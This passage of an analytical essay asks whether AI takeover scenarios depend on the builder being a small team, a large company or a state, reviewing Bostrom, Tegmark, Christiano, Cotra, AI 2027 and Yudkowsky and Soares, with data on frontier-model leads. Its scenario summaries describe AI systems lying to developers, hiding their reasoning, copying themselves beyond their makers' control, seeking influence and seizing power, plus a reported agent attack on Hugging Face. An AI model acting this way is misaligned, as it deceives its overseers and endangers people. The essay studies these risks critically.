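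Surprise matters because somebody could still cut off the AI's electricity before the leap is over. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an AI's owner might come to dominate the world, uses the term "covert capabilities" for those that work only while nobody else knows about them. Its example is a drone swarm that an AI lab hides from the state. If the builder is a famous company with weaker versions on sale, officials already know where to look, and a large staff includes more people who might warn them. Surprise is then less likely but still possible, because a few days is very little time to react. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

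This scenario can still work when the team has rivals. If the leap takes five days, a competitor seven weeks behind won't have begun its own leap when the first one ends. But rivals make it harder for the team to find the design first, because thousands of well-paid researchers with far more chips are also looking. The AI would also have to improve further before it could win. In the original scenario, an AI that passed human level faced only humans, but now it would face companies and governments that already use very capable AI.

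### The Omega team

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a more businesslike takeover. The Omega team is a group inside an AI company, and most of their colleagues consider them dreamers. They build an AI called Prometheus, which is worse than people at many things but extremely good at programming AI systems. They start it on a Friday morning, and by nightfall it has redesigned itself into version 10, which they put to work earning money.

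It begins on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. Prometheus can do about half of the tasks. It writes a simple program for each kind, and the Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon. Every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars of pay. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $1 million in ten doublings, or a little over three days. The Omegas stop at about $1 million a day because earning more would attract attention.

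The Omegas go on to sell films and series that Prometheus makes, and then inventions, through companies that appear unrelated. They set up news channels, win viewers' trust and gradually shift politics in the direction they want, until an alliance they control governs the world. The Omegas give the orders throughout, so this is a takeover by people with an obedient AI. Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might escape and take over itself.

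With today's computing needs, the Omega team's plan would fail on that Friday morning. A few idealists could perhaps hide the purpose of a few rooms of computers from their colleagues, but the machines for a leading training run cost billions of dollars, which the company's finance chief would notice. The whole company would have to take part in the the project.

The team's earnings wouldn't solve this. At $1 million a day, it would need 19 years to pay for xAI's $7 billion Colossus. It could rent around 14,000 H100s at $3 an hour each, about 7% as many chips as Colossus has. That might be plenty for an AI that is already superhuman, but it wouldn't be enough for the team to catch up with the leading developers by using the same methods.

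Even if the Omegas somehow had the computers, competition would spoil their first business. They can double their money only because customers pay human prices for work that a program does for less than half as much. Once anyone can rent a model that does the same tasks, the price falls towards the cost of running the model. Human workers already use models for such tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), estimated that 33–46% of the workers on one Mechanical Turk summarising task were using language models.

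The disguise would also be much less convincing now than in 2017. The public in Tegmark's story has never used a capable AI and doesn't suspect that one is involved. If an unknown firm now released a run of brilliant films or inventions, many people would immediately guess that an AI had made them, and journalists would ask whose it was.

If Prometheus were far enough ahead of its competitors, the Omegas could still sell things that nobody else could make. But they would then succeed because of the size of their lead, and would not need the disguise.

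### One project far enough ahead

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the project that gains a decisive strategic advantage doesn't have to be small and can belong to a company or a state. It has to start its takeoff first and finish before anyone catches up, copies its gains or shuts it down. Whoever controls the project, or the AI itself, then has to use the advantage.

Let T be the time from the start of rapid progress to unassailable power, and let L be the leader's lead over the runner-up. If T is less than L, the leader finishes before the runner-up's rapid progress starts. If T is greater than L, the runner-up has already been making rapid progress for T − L when the leader finishes, and other projects may not be far behind.

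Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Almost any lead would satisfy the condition in a fast takeoff and hardly any would in a slow one, so the length of leads matters mainly for moderate takeoffs.

T continues after the AI becomes brilliant. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a new weapon may need electricity, physical experiments and time to integrate it into an army. A country with nuclear missiles may also be able to strike back after losing a war, so the leader would have to find and disable those missiles or shield itself from them. The essay also says that an advantage nobody is willing to use shouldn't count. In the early Cold War, some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could deliver atomic bombs, but Eisenhower balked at the number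 of dead, which might not deter an AI with the wrong goals.

When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Hanson again doubted that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everyone else combined. He compared Bostrom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith building himself an industry and threatening the town with it.

This part of Bostrom's argument is stronger if the builder is large. A company with several hundred thousand of the best chips has far more than a tiny fraction of the resources for AI research, so it has a much smaller gap to close. However, it also has competitors of a similar size.

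### How long are the leads?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

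If seven weeks is a fair estimate of L, Bostrom's scenario requires a takeoff that lasts only days or a few weeks. But the figure measures how long a model stays in first place, and the model that replaces it can come from the same developer. A company's lead may therefore last longer than its model's.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, show how soon a capability becomes available to everybody with enough chips. Epoch AI found that in the first part of 2026 they trailed the best closed models by four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that several major open models had come out roughly two to six months behind. As of 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows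 by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

The lead between countries is longer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against training on other companies' models could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

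Leads also vary by subject, and the general index may not show the ones that matter in a conflict. On tests of hacking ability, Barry reports that open models are six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Public tests may overrate open models in general. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

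All these figures leave out models that nobody outside the developer has tested. Suppose the leader keeps a new model to itself for A months, and the runner-up later keeps an equally good one to itself for B months. The true lead is the public gap plus A − B. If the leader waits nine months and the runner-up waits one, a public gap of seven weeks means a true lead of nearly ten months. The public gap equals the true lead if both wait equally long, and overstates it if the runner-up waits longer.

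The leader probably has more reason to wait before releasing a model. It can use the model for its own research without worrying that a competitor will soon release something better, while a company that is behind needs to show customers and investors that it is catching up. Late in 2026, Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in encryption. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* quotes the company as saying it used "unreleased Claude models". A ranking of public models that day would not have reflected whatever those models could do.

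Even some moderate takeoffs would be short enough to fit within a true lead of ten months. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has such a lead.

### Can a slow takeoff have one winner?

People who expect a slower takeoff usually expect several winners. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AGI, and that competitors would have time to improve their own to match it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* expects today's language models to need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, and therefore considers a decisive advantage less likely. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) had already expressed some dissent from the view that a slower takeoff would produce several winners, and Kokotajlo argued against that view in detail in 2019.

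Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that even in such a world, there was at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to take over.

He argued from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough at the old speed of progress, a three-year lead would be enough at ten times that speed, and a lead of about four months would be enough at a hundred times.

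Kokotajlo thought a project could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Every project can use public discoveries, but only the leader can use its own secret ones, so it has more to work with than anyone else even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. He didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because human spies would still need years to work their way into an organisation. He also didn't expect the project to need customers soon, since DeepMind's parent company had kept funding it through years of losses.

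Today's public gaps look quite different after conversion into years of progress at the old speed:

| Public gap | Length | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model's time at the top | 7 weeks | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| Open models behind closed ones | 4 months | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months | 5.8 years | 58 years |

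Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is 30 years. At the highest speed, the gap between the countries would meet that standard, and so would the gap between closed and open models. The median time at the top would fall well short of it.

One reader pointed out that the Germany of 1939, placed in 1910, would have run out of fuel because nobody could yet supply the imports it relied on. Another said that the 30-year figure applied to large countries, and that an AI project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would have to double in size about 17 times just to match the world. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's wealth and ruled the region three years later.

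Christiano objected on economic grounds. He thought AI progress came much less from a few brilliant people talking to each other than from computing power, energy, data and other software, which a project needs to buy from the rest of the economy. If a project keeps valuable technology to itself, a competitor that sells similar technology will earn more, buy more computers and pull ahead. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already have to account for a large part of the world's spending, and Christiano would call a project that large a coalition of states. But he agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

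Kokotajlo answered that a government could let its companies sell AI and grow rich, then tax them to fund a project that shared nothing. Another reader suggested that a company could more easily have both secrecy and revenue by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Frontier developers now do this, though competitors can still learn from the AI's answers.

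Christiano's argument about money has held up better than Kokotajlo's example of DeepMind, because few owners could now fund a frontier project that had no customers. This part of the scenario does depend on who the builder is.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake, which he thought none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and the world produces 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone starts producing ideas ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks, and the leader needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

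He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, the leading project's lead in time stays constant if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. Public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, which shrinks the gap in seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

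The mistake undermines the table above, which assumes that each gap keeps its length while everything speeds up. If the leader's stock of secret ideas didn't grow at all, a gap of seven weeks would shrink to five days at ten times the speed, and would give the leader the same advantage as it does now. One reader wondered whether power might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model than his own. On that model, the leader's advantage doesn't shrink during the takeoff, but it grows only as fast as the leader collects secrets that others don't rediscover.

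The argument still works if one company does a large share of the world's AI research behind closed doors. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the important research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He had also stopped thinking mainly about wars between a company and a state. He thought it more likely that an AI would first gain control of the company that made or bought it, and that the company would then gain control of its government through lobbying and some trickery.

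Publicity also gives other countries a reason to sabotage an American company's data centres, which are easy to find, if they believe the company is about to gain a decisive advantage. A large staff shortens the company's lead by making leaks more likely, and selling models shortens it by letting competitors learn from them. A single winner is still possible, but each of these factors makes it harder for the company to gain a decisive advantage before its lead runs out.

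The table shows the most serious mark that each change produces, with the step it affects.

| Change to the builder | Basement seed AI | Omega team | Bostrom's single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs billions of dollars | Broken (getting hardware) | Broken (hiding the project) | Unaffected |
| It has thousands of employees | Weakened (surprise) | Weakened (secrecy) | Weakened (keeping its gains) |
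| The public knows about it | Weakened (surprise) | Broken (disguise) | Weakened (avoiding sabotage) |
| It has sold weaker versions | Weakened (surprise) | Weakened (disguise) | Weakened (keeping its gains) |
| A state owns it | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Rivals are weeks or months behind | Weakened (finding the design first) | Broken (early earnings) | Broken, unless the takeoff is shorter than the lead |

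### The careful team that gets there first

The people who feared that a small team's AI would take over the world also planned for a small team to prevent it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be making AI safe on its own, so his institute's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of finding a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders had to have worried about safety from the very beginning, far more than any existing project did. He allowed that they didn't have to work in MIRI's own basement.

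Building a safe AGI first would achieve little if a careless team built a dangerous one the next year. The plan therefore also called for using the safe AI to stop all competing projects, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act. In 2019, Kokotajlo imagined a gentler version, in which a project that could take over the world chose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI.

In effect, the rescuers needed a decisive strategic advantage of their own and had to get it by a slower route. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said in the same conversation that the quickest way to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A team that designed for safety would build something very different. If safety adds S months to the work and stopping the others takes P months, the careful team needs a head start of more than S + P months.

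A small, careful team could conceivably have taken extra time over its design and still stopped everyone else if AGI depended on a few deep insights and the team had the best researchers, because it might then be years ahead. This is much less plausible when a typical model leads for seven weeks. A six-month delay would have been almost twice as long as o1's lead. GPT-4 led for a year, which would have covered the delay and left six months to stop everyone else, but a small team also has to find the money for the computers.

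Two of MIRI's guests doubted that safety had to come first in this way. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, thought the more technical safety research people did, the later they could add its results to a system. Dario Amodei wasn't convinced that an AI was dangerous just because it contained learned components nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was happy to borrow some components, such as a vision system, but didn't think anyone could add a safe overall design to a finished AI.

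Whether AGI needs a careful builder depends on who was right. If safety can come later, careful researchers don't have to build AGI first, because they can publish their methods or work for whichever company is ahead. Otherwise, a careful developer has to be at the front from the start, which now takes billions of dollars. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which has that much money but also has customers to satisfy and competitors close behind it.

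Stopping the other projects, by contrast, has become easier in one respect. Nobody could have found every small group of programmers who might be writing a seed AI, so the plan needed a superintelligence to do it. Dangerous projects now need enormous data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers, so a government wouldn't need an AGI to stop American companies from building one. In June 2026, a letter from the commerce secretary was enough to get two of the world's most capable models taken offline.

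A letter from Washington doesn't bind Chinese developers, though, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the average gaps of recent years still held when a careful American company built the first AGI, the company would have about four months before anyone with enough chips could run a comparable system.

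## Takeover scenarios that work with a large commercial builder

Four months is a short lead for a company that wants to stop its rivals, but an AI takeover may not require any developer to be ahead. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described two ways in *What failure looks like* that humanity could lose control to AI that much of the economy is already using. He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly outclasses everyone else, was probably wrong. He didn't say who built the first of these systems, which hardly matters in his scenarios.

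### Two stories without a builder

Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can try many messages and see which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but no such trial shows whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano's first story follows from that gap:

1. Organisations everywhere use AI to improve numbers such as profits and reported crime.
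2. The AI becomes better at this than any human planner.
3. The numbers stop reflecting what people wanted. The police reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors' advisers persuade them that their money is doing good when it isn't.
4. People correct the targets, until the system is so complicated that they need AI to design the corrections.
5. Reformers have to overcome millions of AIs pursuing their own targets, and any country that slows down falls behind.

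There may be no date on which humanity loses control. People get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong.

If a state built AI in secret and kept it to itself, the first step of this scenario would not happen, because businesses and investors would never get the AI. A smaller version could still happen inside the government. Soviet factories, which had no shareholders to please, met their output targets with goods that nobody wanted, and a ministry run by AI could fail in much the same way.

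Christiano's second story has a more definite end. Training tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. If some of them amount to wanting influence, they will score well too, because doing a good job is a good way to get more responsibility. If developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

At first these AIs are useful, though occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes people's money and disappears. Humanity loses control once it depends on so many of them that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Christiano expected this to happen during a war, a cyberattack or some other emergency, when a few systems misbehave and the disturbance causes other systems to misbehave too. Afterwards the remaining AIs are too sophisticated to get rid of.

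In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. That could happen to a government that built its own AI at least as easily as to a company's customers. One reader complained that Christiano's wording hid how violent this could be, since AIs that ended up in charge would also control the armies.

Christiano acknowledged that very fast progress would make wide deployment less likely. He thought the same basic problems would then occur inside one AI lab. The second story is therefore weaker if the builder is secret, because the economy would not depend on its AI, but the AI may still seek influence.

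### Magma and Alex

Three years later, Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do any research a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people. Magma then rewards it for completing tasks, with people judging much of its work.

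The judges sometimes make mistakes, and Alex understands them well enough to notice. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by lying about it. She expects training to teach Alex to look honest and obedient, whether or not it is.

Magma then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research that will make the company money. The copies design better chips, improve their own software and earn money for more hardware. Magma's researchers are soon like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They can still see whether profits are rising, but they can't judge individual decisions. Magma gradually loses control during this period, and Alex attempts a takeover once it expects to succeed.

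The takeover doesn't require Magma to sell Alex to anyone. The copies have internet access, so outsiders would see their products and discoveries but might never use the model. A secret state builder could train Alex the same way and would have military reasons to deploy it. That builder might allow Alex less contact with the outside world, which would weaken the last step.

Cotra called her exact story "very unlikely". She assumed that AI companies would race ahead, that this kind of training would keep working at larger scales, and that companies would take only basic precautions against a takeover. She didn't claim that the assumptions about racing and precautions were true. They don't exactly describe OpenAI, which in 2026 paused training and shelved a model over its behaviour.

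### OpenBrain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a forecast. Its fictional builder, OpenBrain, is a company of about 3,000 people in early 2026 that sells its early models. The scenario gives it $35 billion in revenue for the year. (OpenAI's reported annualised revenue was about twice that by September 2026.)

In AI 2027, OpenBrain stops releasing its best models in January 2027 and uses them for its own research. Only the team, the company's leaders, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what its model Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain briefs the government because the executive branch is basically the only body that can stop it. The president considers nationalising the company but holds off because his advisers tell him that would destroy what makes it valuable.

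By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. But the company improves its algorithms only four times as fast as it would without AI, because other things besides coding also slow research down.

The next model, Agent-4, has its own goals. Researchers catch it lying about research that could expose those goals, and the news leaks. In the race ending, company leaders and officials decide to carry on because China is only months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4. By this point humanity has effectively lost control, and the public has used weaker models but never Agent-4. The AIs don't kill everyone until 2030, after governments have let them run armies and factories.

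These steps would be almost the same if a secret state project built the AI. The scenario already includes something like this, since China brings its best researchers together under state direction and also ends up with a misaligned AI. A state laboratory might well suppress the leak that gives OpenBrain its last chance to stop.

### Galvanic and Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also chose a company as the builder, the fictional Galvanic. Its model, Sable, has long-term memory and reasons in a form people can't read. Galvanic leaves Sable running overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

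During the run, Sable works out that its aims differ from Galvanic's and starts planning to protect them. It later runs copies of itself on computers that Galvanic doesn't control, acquires money and finds people to help it. Eventually it releases an engineered disease. The survivors depend on AI for treatment and labour until it no longer needs them.

Galvanic arguably loses control that night, because from then on it sees only what Sable lets it see. Weaker AIs are already on sale, but the public hasn't used this version. The plot would work with any owner that had enough chips, though the escape would be harder if that owner were a state that kept its computers off the internet.

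As in the old story of AGI built in a basement, one AI makes a sudden leap in private, and nobody notices in time. Galvanic's main role is to supply the hardware that a basement team couldn't afford.

| Scenario | Builder | When humanity loses control | Is that AI public by then? | Effect of a secret state builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first story | Not specified | No clear date | Yes | Broken (wide use), except inside the government |
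| Christiano, second story | Not specified | When it couldn't recover from a joint failure | Yes | Weakened (dependence) |
| Cotra | One company | After many copies start work | Not necessarily | Weakened (outside contact) |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A company close to the government | When Agent-4 designs its successor | No | Unaffected |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One company | During the overnight run | No | Weakened (escape) |

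### Speed and number

These scenarios differ in more than their builders. A comparison of seven takeover scenarios in 2021 separated them by how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI takes over or many do, and how the AI's goals go wrong. The builder wasn't one of its main variables. The first two variables give four combinations:

| | One AI takes over | Many AIs take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | The brain in a box | Flash economy |
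| **Gradual progress** | Kokotajlo's slower takeoff with one winner | Christiano's two stories |

In "Flash economy", a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several AIs become superintelligent within months and take over most production. People enjoy free housing and luxury goods for a while, until the AIs use up the farmland, water or oxygen that humans need. The scenario requires that the key breakthrough leaks or somebody shares it, whereas the basement story requires the builder to keep it secret.

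A large company could be the builder in any of the four boxes, so learning that the first AGI will need 200,000 chips would rule out most small teams but wouldn't show whether progress will be sudden or whether one AI will win. In the Sable scenario, an AI at a large company makes a sudden jump. A small team could start a gradual process by publishing a method that thousands of businesses then adopted.

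A slow takeover scenario needs a reason why people keep deploying dangerous AI for years after the first warnings, and the usual one is commercial competition. The builder therefore matters more than in a fast scenario, where nobody has time to react. One reader of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, guessed that three years with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. If that guess is right, speed matters a lot even when the builder stays the same.

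The single-superintelligence scenario was already a minority view by then. A survey published in 2021 asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had happened. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 34% to Christiano's two stories together, 26% to war or misuse by people, and the rest to other causes.

### What a company adds and what it removes

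A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to run many copies of it. In an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. He said it would then be too late to reverse the change, because the AIs would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anybody who tried.

Customers also give a commercial AI access that one built in secret by a small team would have to steal. For an agent to pay bills, a firm has to connect it to the firm's accounts, and for it to fix software, the firm has to let it change the code. An AI with bad goals could misuse those permissions without having to hack into the firm's systems.

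Dependence makes it disruptive to take the permissions away, though so far the disruption seems bearable. Anthropic's two best models were offline for at least 18 days in June 2026, which was a nuisance for customers but not a disaster. But those customers could switch to other companies' models, and a fault that affected all the leading models at once would be harder to cope with.

AI that does AI research adds a different danger, because its mistakes or deceptions could affect the next model. The takeover scenario in *AI 2027* depends more on this than on access to customers' systems. A state laboratory could also automate its research, but a company already running thousands of agents has a head start.

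Selling weaker versions first removes some of the surprise, but a developer can draw the wrong lesson from their failures. Cotra points out that if Magma just penalises Alex for a failed attempt to seize control, it may teach Alex to be more patient. Christiano worried that if people dealt well with small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

A company with rivals also can't assume that its AI will be the only powerful one. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) put two American rivals only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

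Competing developers can expose each other's failures, but only if their AIs don't cooperate with one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, which shows that many copies of an AI from one developer aren't independent checks. Because OpenAI was running all of them, the attack doesn't show that competing companies' AIs would work together.

### An argument with no builder in it

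Christiano's two stories and the three about companies all rely on the claim that training may give an AI goals its developers didn't intend. Developers reward behaviour they can see, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI whose goal is to keep its position may give the same answers as one whose goal is to help people, until it gets a chance to do something else. An AI can also achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off.

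The argument doesn't depend on who owns the developer, how large its budget is or how many people it employs. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, argued in 2008 that such drives would appear in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design". *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* makes a similar case based on today's development methods, and argues that disaster is likely by default even if the developers have good intentions. A military project and a company that use the same methods should therefore expect the same problem.

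Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and is highly capable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
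4. Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of the premises specifies who builds the AI, but the builder could affect several of the probabilities. Halving the third and fourth would reduce the 5% to about 1.3%.

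Suppose training produces dangerous goals with probability m, somebody finds them in time with probability f, and the developer then corrects them with probability c. The chance that dangerous goals remain is m(1 − fc). If m is 50% and both f and c are 80%, the result is 18%. If f and c fall to 40%, it is 42%. The numbers are made up, but they show that the builder can matter a great deal through f and c even if it has no effect on m.

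A rich company can pay for a large safety team, but its investors and competitors give it reasons not to wait for the team's results. Customers find the faults that affect them, such as an agent that deletes their code. Cotra expected ordinary safety training to deal with most of these faults, because a company needs to fix them before it can sell the model. She didn't expect this training to reveal whether the model would seize power if it could.

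User feedback can even change m. GPT-4o probably learned some of its flattery from users' ratings, which a secret project wouldn't have had. But a secret project's model might learn to flatter the project's staff if they were the only people who rated it.

Secrecy mostly lowers f because fewer people check the AI, as Kokotajlo feared. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI if there are fewer systems and more human work goes into each deployment. In that respect, a slow, well-staffed state project could be safer than a market with many AI systems.

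In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo listed five ways for an AI to go wrong. In the first four, the AI has the wrong goals, its goals break down in new circumstances, it understands them differently from its makers, or it has exactly the intended goals but they have terrible side effects. In the fifth, the AI does just what its makers wanted, but they were selfish or reckless. Replacing the makers could directly fix only this fifth kind of misalignment.

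### Were the scenarios rewritten?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes reports that most AI safety researchers now regard the old picture of a small team building AGI as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". Many of them still worry about a takeover. Critics can reasonably ask whether these researchers just replaced the small team with a corporation that has hundreds of thousands of chips when the small team failed to appear, and what kind of builder would have reassured them.

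The dates suggest that these scenarios weren't simply rewritten after the fact. Christiano published his version in March 2019, more than a year before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. He had long disagreed with Yudkowsky about sudden takeoffs, so he wasn't trying to save a forecast of his own. Cotra's account came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, was already replying to people who called the picture of a single AI from a single project "very unrealistic".

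Christiano also told a reader why he wrote about a more ordinary world. He wanted people to separate objections to the claim that there is any risk at all from objections to factors that would make the risk worse, such as a fast takeoff.

The charge is fairer when applied to Yudkowsky. In 2011 he expected a small team, and in 2025 he and Soares wrote about a large company but kept the idea of a sudden leap made in private. He didn't hide the change, since he had publicly acknowledged the importance of computing power in 2021. But someone who reads only the Galvanic scenario wouldn't learn that Yudkowsky had once expected a small team to build AGI.

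Changing a forecast when the facts change is normal, provided the new version could also turn out wrong. *AI 2027* can be checked because it gives dates, revenues and lead times. Its authors have since pushed back their expected dates, and the 2026 scenario corrects the size of OpenBrain's lead. The story of Sable is much harder to check, because Yudkowsky and Soares say they can predict the ending but not the route.

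### Which early claims were premises?

It is better to judge which failed details were illustrations by what the writers said at the time, since defenders of the theory would find it convenient to call them all illustrations. The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe was an illustration, because nobody forecast that a mathematician would destroy the solar system. Bostrom's AI that turns the world into paperclips was another. In his 2014 version it manages production in a factory, which suggests that he wasn't committed to the idea of an AI built in a basement.

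The basement team was a forecast, not just an illustration. Yudkowsky expected a small team and a single seed AI. Both expectations look bad so far, although Byrnes still defends something close to them.

His premises included the claims that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode and that better algorithms matter more than hardware. Neither requires a small builder, but the second made one look plausible. Omohundro's premise is about AI of any design and doesn't specify who builds it.

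The same test applies to the newer writers. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely, and Cotra said much the same of hers, so their details are illustrations. The details in *AI 2027* are harder to excuse this way because, although it describes itself as one of many possible futures, it also says that its goal is "predictive accuracy".

### How much confidence to lose

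The best reason to lose confidence in the wider theory is that part of it relied on the same claims as the prediction of a small builder. Yudkowsky's claims that insights are scarce and improvements don't spread made both a basement team and a sudden leap plausible. A sudden leap was a large part of the reason to think humanity would get only one try at making AI safe. If the claims were wrong, developers may get many tries on weaker systems, and the danger should look smaller even though the argument about goals hasn't changed.

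The mistaken forecast is also evidence about how reliable the forecasters were. They reasoned from evolution and a few old programs about a technology nobody had built, and they got its economics badly wrong. They used similar reasoning to predict its goals. Later writers didn't form their views fully independently. Cotra thanks both Christiano and Yudkowsky for influencing her account, and Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were new.

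Someone who starts out 60% confident in the whole theory might think a large commercial builder had a 30% chance of emerging if the theory was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. Seeing that builder should reduce their confidence to about 43%. If they think the chance was 50% if the theory was right, their confidence should fall only to about 56%. Someone who cares only about the claim that training produces unintended goals may think that claim had no bearing on who the builder would be, in which case the builder alone gives them no reason to change their mind.

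Defenders can reply that this last claim has its own evidence. Christiano accepted it while rejecting the sudden leap by a single AI, so it doesn't depend on the basement scenario. Developers have also seen milder versions of the problem, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the attack on Hugging Face. These cases show that large, well-funded companies with many researchers can train systems that do things their developers didn't want, though neither shows that a model has a lasting desire for power.

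The reply is convincing for unintended behaviour but weaker for takeover. The record should make people considerably less confident that one project will leap ahead without warning, and somewhat less trusting of detailed stories by the people who expected that. It should change their estimate of how often training goes wrong less, because researchers can now test that directly on the models companies build. Finding a model that hides its aims, or finding none after a long series of serious attempts, should affect that estimate more than who correctly predicted what kind of group would build AGI.
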